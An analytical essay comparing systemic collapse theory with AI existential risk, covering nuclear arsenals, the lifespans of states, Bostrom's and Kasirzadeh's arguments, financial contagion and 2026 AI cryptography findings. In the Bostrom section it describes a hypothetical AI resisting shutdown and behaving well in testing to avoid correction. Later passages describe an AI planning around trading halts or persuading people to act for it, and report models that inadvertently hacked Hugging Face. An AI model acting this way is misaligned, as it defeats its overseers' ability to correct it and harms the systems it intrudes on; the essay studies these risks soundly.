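The chapter most directly about a dangerous technology concerns nuclear weapons, which Drumm describes as a "self-destruct system". In *Producing Collapse*, Mian and Pelopidas (2022) use the historian E. P. Thompson's term "exterminist structure" for the weapons and the institutions that research, build, justify and maintain them. Nine states held about 13,400 warheads in 2020. Earlier societies did not know when or how they would collapse, but Mian and Pelopidas point out that the leaders of these states could choose when. A long-range missile flying at 25,000 kilometers an hour covers 10,000 kilometers in 24 minutes.

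Mian and Pelopidas show how a wish for safety helped enlarge nuclear arsenals. American planners wanted to limit the damage of a war by destroying enemy weapons before launch, and assumed this might take more than one warhead per target. Suppose each side wants two warheads for every one the other has. If both start with 1,000, the first builds up to 2,000, the second responds with 4,000, and no totals above zero can satisfy both. This loop is endogenous in Centeno's sense, because each side's precautions give the other a reason to build more.

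They also explain why the danger is hard to see. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that people had become able to cause more destruction than they could imagine. Specialists are not much help, because deterrence requires them to project perfect control. Admiral Jean Philippon, President Charles de Gaulle's chief of staff, admitted in his memoirs that a bomber had taken off with a nuclear weapon because of a technical failure and that he had never told de Gaulle. American planners also left fire out of their damage estimates because it was harder to predict than blast, in effect counting it as zero. Yet climate models suggest that soot from burning cities could cool the Earth for more than a decade, and that a war with a few hundred weapons could starve billions of people.

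Mian and Pelopidas are perhaps too quick to treat confidence in nuclear control as ideology. No state has reported an accidental nuclear explosion, and nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would be a 47 percent chance of getting through 75 years without one.

None of the twenty chapters has AI in its title, and Mian and Pelopidas do not discuss it. The publisher's page for the book mentions AI only in the biography of Larcey, whose work for Britain's innovation agency covers it. If AI comes up in passing, it is most likely in Haydn Belfield's chapter on recovery and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Anyone who draws lessons about AI from the book is therefore mostly applying its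 contributors' arguments about other subjects.

### Do societies age?

Anders Sandberg's chapter suggests that societies do not become more likely to collapse as they age. Sivadas explains in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* that Sandberg extended Samuel Arbesman's 2011 finding that the lifetimes of empires follow an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, so an empire that has lasted 500 years is no more likely to fall next year than one that has lasted 50.

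In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper reaches the same conclusion from 87 civilizations that lasted between 14 and 1,150 years. He estimates a constant risk of collapse of 0.35 percent a year. At that rate, half of them would be gone after about 198 years, not the 82 years Harper gives as the half-life.

Marten Scheffer and his coauthors reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They studied 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and found that the risk of ending rises steeply for the first two centuries and then levels off. Harper's data may fit this pattern too. His fitted curve starts at about 107 civilizations, though he had only 87, and one would expect such an overshoot if young civilizations were safer than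 his constant rate implies.

A state's measured lifespan also depends on how the state is defined. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp defines a state by its centralized institutions, which extract resources by coercion and impose rules on a population, and he gives only approximate lifespans. Counting Rome as one state gives a very different age from counting the republic and the empire separately.

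Scheffer and his coauthors conclude that understanding resilience is as important as understanding triggers such as droughts and coups. This partly supports Centeno's interest in structure, though they do not rank resilience above triggers. A process that takes two centuries to weaken a kingdom is also a poor guide to how quickly a new technology might have a similar effect.

### From past societies to present technology

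A list of conditions that come before collapses does not show that those conditions cause them. Suppose 80 of 100 societies have divided elites, and a quarter collapse whether their elites are divided or not. Of the 25 that collapse, 20 will have divided elites. A historian who studied only those 25 would find divided elites in 80 percent of them and might blame the division. The mistake would become obvious only when someone looked at the 75 survivors and found divided elites in 60 of them, also 80 percent. Hagstrom and Levin describe the same error in research on warning signs.

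Centeno told Drumm that "the real question we can't address" is why some societies that have the conditions for collapse do not collapse. The societies in the book that survived help answer it, but there are too few of them. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the book has only eight historical chapters, so at least half of the combinations would be untested even if conditions and outcomes matched perfectly in all eight.

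Haldon objects that accounts of collapse tend "to push lots of years into very small sentences", which hides how a collapse happened and why others in a similar position escaped. In Haldon's own field, for example, the eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted about a thousand years longer than the western half, so any short explanation of Rome's fall that applies equally to both halves must be wrong or incomplete.

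The historical risk of 0.35 percent a year should not be read as a forecast for a world with nuclear weapons or AI. The states in these datasets were premodern, and when one fell, others usually survived. There is only one global economy, and it has never collapsed, so nobody can calculate its failure rate from past cases.

The comparison can suggest better questions about a particular technology. The most useful may be about hysteresis, meaning whether the system would recover once the original fault was fixed. If a hospital's computers fail but the staff still have paper forms and know how to use them, the outage resembles the ash cloud. If the forms and skills are gone, fixing the computers may not be enough. The loss of farmers' local knowledge, a risk described in the 2021 paper, is a problem of this kind, because switching off the software would not bring the knowledge back. Researchers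 could test this without a theory of why Rome fell, by asking farmers who have used such a system for ten years to plan a season without it.

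## Systemic risk and existential risk from AI compared

On December 9, 2013, Nick Bostrom spoke to Centeno's research community at Princeton about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford group that Bostrom directed, recorded the title as "Superintelligence: Risks Related to the Future of AI?" The topic was at the edge of what the Princeton group covered. Centeno appears to have published no reply, so anyone comparing the two men's views has to infer Centeno's from his work on other systems.

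### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half of this definition covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover what they lost. Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* but limits her own to humanity.

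The argument that AI could cause such a catastrophe rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a highly intelligent system could have a trivial or harmful one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Their bodies also contain material it could use. The system would bear people no malice, but they could not prevent the harm if it planned much better than they did.

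The two theses do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Orthogonality concerns what is possible, and engineers do not pick goals at random. The argument also depends on the premise that engineers might get a goal wrong and be unable to correct it later. Mistakes in ordinary software show up in use and get fixed, but a system that expects correction to interfere with its goal has a reason to behave well until nobody can correct it. Good behavior in testing is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe, much as a long record of absorbing shocks is weak evidence that a network is sound.

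### Where the two accounts differ

In Bostrom's argument, the harm comes from a capable agent pursuing a goal, whereas a normal accident doesn't require anyone to aim at harm. By inference, Centeno would look for the danger in the links among many AI systems, and between them and banks or power grids. Even AI systems that did exactly what their operators wanted could be part of such an accident, just as prudent banks failed in 2008.

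The two categories also differ in severity. Centeno's definition of collapse requires damage that outlasts its cause, but the damage need not be permanent. Other states took over the territory of the western Roman Empire, for example, and some eventually grew richer than it had been. No such recovery would follow an existential catastrophe. The two categories can overlap, however. Companies within the global system would build a superintelligence, so a catastrophe it caused would be endogenous and could meet Centeno's definition as well as Bostrom's.

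The contrast in pace is less clear. Bostrom's scenario is abrupt, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". The collapses Centeno describes may take centuries, but a blackout can spread in minutes. The gradual part of his account is mostly the loss of slack before a collapse.

Centeno can cite real failures as evidence, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but none came close to ending the global economy, so he also has to extrapolate to reach the worst case. Bostrom has no past superintelligence to study and reasons from what a goal-directed agent would have reason to do. Such an argument requires every premise to hold. Five independent premises that are each 80 percent likely have only a 33 percent chance of all being true, though a 33 percent chance of extinction would still be intolerable.

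Centeno's framework implies three remedies, slack, redundancy and separation, which limit how far a fault can spread, whatever its origin. People who accept Bostrom's argument mostly want alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) or limits on AI's capability. A government could pursue all of these, but they sometimes conflict. Ten independent AI developers are safer than one if the danger is that every farm or bank will fail at once. But if a single bad system is enough to ruin everyone, and each developer has a 1 percent chance of building one, having ten developers raises the risk from 1 percent to almost 10 percent.

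### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh tries to combine the two accounts by distinguishing two routes to an existential catastrophe. Her decisive hypothesis, which is close to Bostrom's view, has three premises. The first is that a misaligned superintelligence is the original disturbance. The second is that the world's infrastructure is so closely connected to the superintelligence that its influence can spread everywhere. The third is that dependencies run mostly in one direction, so nothing counteracts that influence. Predators decline when they run out of prey, but a system that acquires more computing power becomes better at acquiring still more.

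The second of these premises is about coupling, so even the decisive scenario depends partly on the kind of world Centeno describes. Separating critical systems from the network might slow that scenario down.

On her accumulative hypothesis, the disturbances come from many AI systems, each of which affects only some parts of society and could not cause a catastrophe alone. Their effects interact, as when fake videos make people distrust a government that is trying to calm a bank run. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself, until some trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

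Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, false content has overwhelmed public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids across three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

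Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends most on the premise that self-correction declines. For example, a society that can withstand a shock of size 100 might lose 8 points of this capacity each year to AI-related damage and regain 5 through repairs. After 16 years its capacity would be 52, so it would survive a shock of 50. A year later its capacity would be 49, and the same shock would cause it to collapse. If repairs restored 8 points a year, the damage would not accumulate. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence that damage outpaces repair, but Kasirzadeh offers a scenario rather than measurements. She recommends simulations and monitoring to fill this gap.

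She also considers the objection that earlier societies collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent.

### From systemic risk to global catastrophe

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues based mainly in Cambridge, discusses permanence in more detail. The paper covers catastrophes on the scale of the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. It avoids the term "existential risk" because deciding which outcomes are as bad as extinction requires a value judgment.

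Their framework separates a hazard, such as a pandemic or an advanced AI system, from the world's vulnerability to it. They draw on Centeno's 2015 article to describe amplification, in which the damage grows beyond the hazard's direct effect. If a hazard has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and half of such hazards would become catastrophes, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent. Halving either figure reduces that risk to 0.25 percent, so engineers who make AI safer and planners who maintain backups would be reducing the same risk.

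Arnscheidt and colleagues treat advanced AI as a hazard that arises within the global system, because economic and geopolitical competition drives its development. They also cite the 2021 paper by Galaz, Centeno and others for the claim that AI in farming will make people more dependent on technology. AI can thus add to both hazard and vulnerability.

The fourth part of the framework is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. After a global collapse, survivors might be unable to industrialize again because earlier generations had burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. Survivors could, however, salvage metal from ruined cities. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit this is speculative, but it describes a way for a systemic collapse to become permanent, which Centeno's definition leaves open.

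They complain that researchers on systemic risk have written little about hazards other than climate change. The complaint is slightly unfair to Centeno's 2023 book, which has a chapter on nuclear weapons, but it is fair about advanced AI.

### The European Union's different meaning

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

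The test mainly concerns scale. The Act refers to harm that can spread along the value chain, from a model to the products that contain it, but it does not require one failure to cause another. A model that could help a terrorist make a weapon might qualify without any cascade. A small credit-scoring model used by every bank in a country probably would not qualify, although it would be a more obvious systemic risk in Centeno's sense.

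### How AI could spread a financial failure

European financial authorities use the term "systemic risk" more as Centeno does. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. The paper warns that current AI rules concentrate on protecting individuals and sheltering firms from liability, and may not do enough about systemic risk.

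They compare eleven existing features of AI with five familiar sources of financial crises: assets that are hard to sell quickly, common exposures, interconnectedness, services with few substitutes, and borrowing. The difficulty of monitoring AI can worsen all five. Reliance on similar models can worsen four, as can reliance on a few suppliers.

When funds borrow, a shared model could turn a small loss into a large one. A fund might have €10 million of its own money and €90 million of debt, all invested in bonds, with lenders who let it hold assets worth up to ten times its own money. If the bonds lose 5 percent, the fund has €95 million of bonds but only €5 million of its own money. It may now hold just €50 million of bonds, so it must sell almost half of them. One fund's sale may not matter much, but if fifty such funds took the same model's advice and own the same bonds, they will try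 to sell €2.25 billion worth at once. If this pushes the price down by another 10 percent, each fund will lose €5 million on its remaining €50 million of bonds and have none of its own money left. The common exposure has then led to a cascading failure, unlike in the example of the hundred farms.

AI could also make the sales faster. So far, flash crashes caused by automated trading have done limited damage, and prices have recovered quickly. Cecchetti and colleagues do not estimate the intensity of any of the risks, so their comparison shows possible routes rather than likely ones. They include loss of human control as a "potential" feature of AI that could worsen four of the five sources.

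They think existing financial tools, with some refinements, can handle the systemic risks from AI. These include circuit breakers, which halt trading, and rules that make banks hold more capital. A halt gives people time to think, which would help if many programs were reacting badly to one another, but much less if one of them could anticipate the halt and plan around it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

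A recent case has elements of both accounts. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

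The shared dependency fits Centeno's account, particularly his worry about how much relies on the internet. Many otherwise separate organizations use the same few algorithms, so one discovery can affect them all. Replacing the algorithms is also slow. Croucher (2026), in *America has a digital asbestos problem*, notes that some security checks are part of a device's chips, and that the US National Security Agency has told operators to plan for new hardware where necessary. Before the December warnings, the government had already moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

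The flaws became urgent because AI became better at finding them, which fits the other account. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The weaknesses announced a little over four months later concerned cryptography in use. The companies are withholding their exact discovery dates, so the interval between announcements is only a rough guide to the pace.

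The case bears only on the part of Bostrom's argument about capability, since nothing in the joint statement suggests that the models had harmful goals or acted against their operators. No core function failed, so it was not a systemic collapse, but there was some contagion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during a week of confusing warnings. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in banking, where doubts about an asset that people had thought safe can start a run.

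The companies' response also combined the two sets of remedies. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, which replaces a shared weak point. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. These steps limit capability, but they can delay attacks for only so long if other laboratories can make the same discoveries.

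### Would resilience stop an adversary?

Redundancy works best against faults that occur independently. If two security schemes each have a 10 percent chance of failing within a decade, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If one discovery could defeat both, that chance can be as high as 10 percent, and an intelligent attacker will look for such a discovery. Otto reports a mild example, in which separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The method does not break either standard in practice.

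In a passage that Willison (2026) posted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought this was an ideal time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world was already changing its cryptography. He made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends. In that case, adding more schemes of the same general kind would not help.

A capable agent with the wrong goals would pose a similar difficulty more widely. Multiplying hazard by vulnerability, as was done earlier, assumes that the hazard does not respond to the defenses, but an agent could concentrate on whatever remained weakest. The 2021 paper does not address this problem. It covers human attackers but treats AI as a component, which can give bad advice or fail at the same time as its copies but does not try to stop its operator from switching it off.

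Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the premise that society should plan around a superintelligent agent. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They expect transformative effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products and others must then adopt them. Their main policy for catastrophic risks is resilience. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

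The cryptography case does not fit easily with their view of pace. A discovery about a common algorithm affects everyone who uses the algorithm, whether or not they have adopted AI. Slow adoption even made things harder, because people were slow to adopt the replacement. But the case is also good evidence that work on resilience can help even when people forecast the wrong danger. Replacement standards were ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers.

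Resilience planning can allow for an opponent that adapts. Cryptographers have long tested their systems against people trying to break them, and a hospital can keep paper records that no software can alter. Such measures would limit what a hostile AI could do without human help. They would not be enough if the AI could persuade people to act for it, so alignment would still be needed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported several breaches involving advanced AI models, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This counts against treating AI only as a passive component, since the models themselves carried out the intrusion. It is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's conclusion, because an inadvertent hack does not show that the models had a lasting harmful goal, and the damage was far from existential.

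OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. If so, people had time to intervene and did not use it, which supports the case for better monitoring and is encouraging for advocates of resilience. The time available to intervene may shrink as models improve. The signatories of an open letter described in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) predicted more, and more complicated, AI-driven attacks within months, and urged organizations to use the "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses first.
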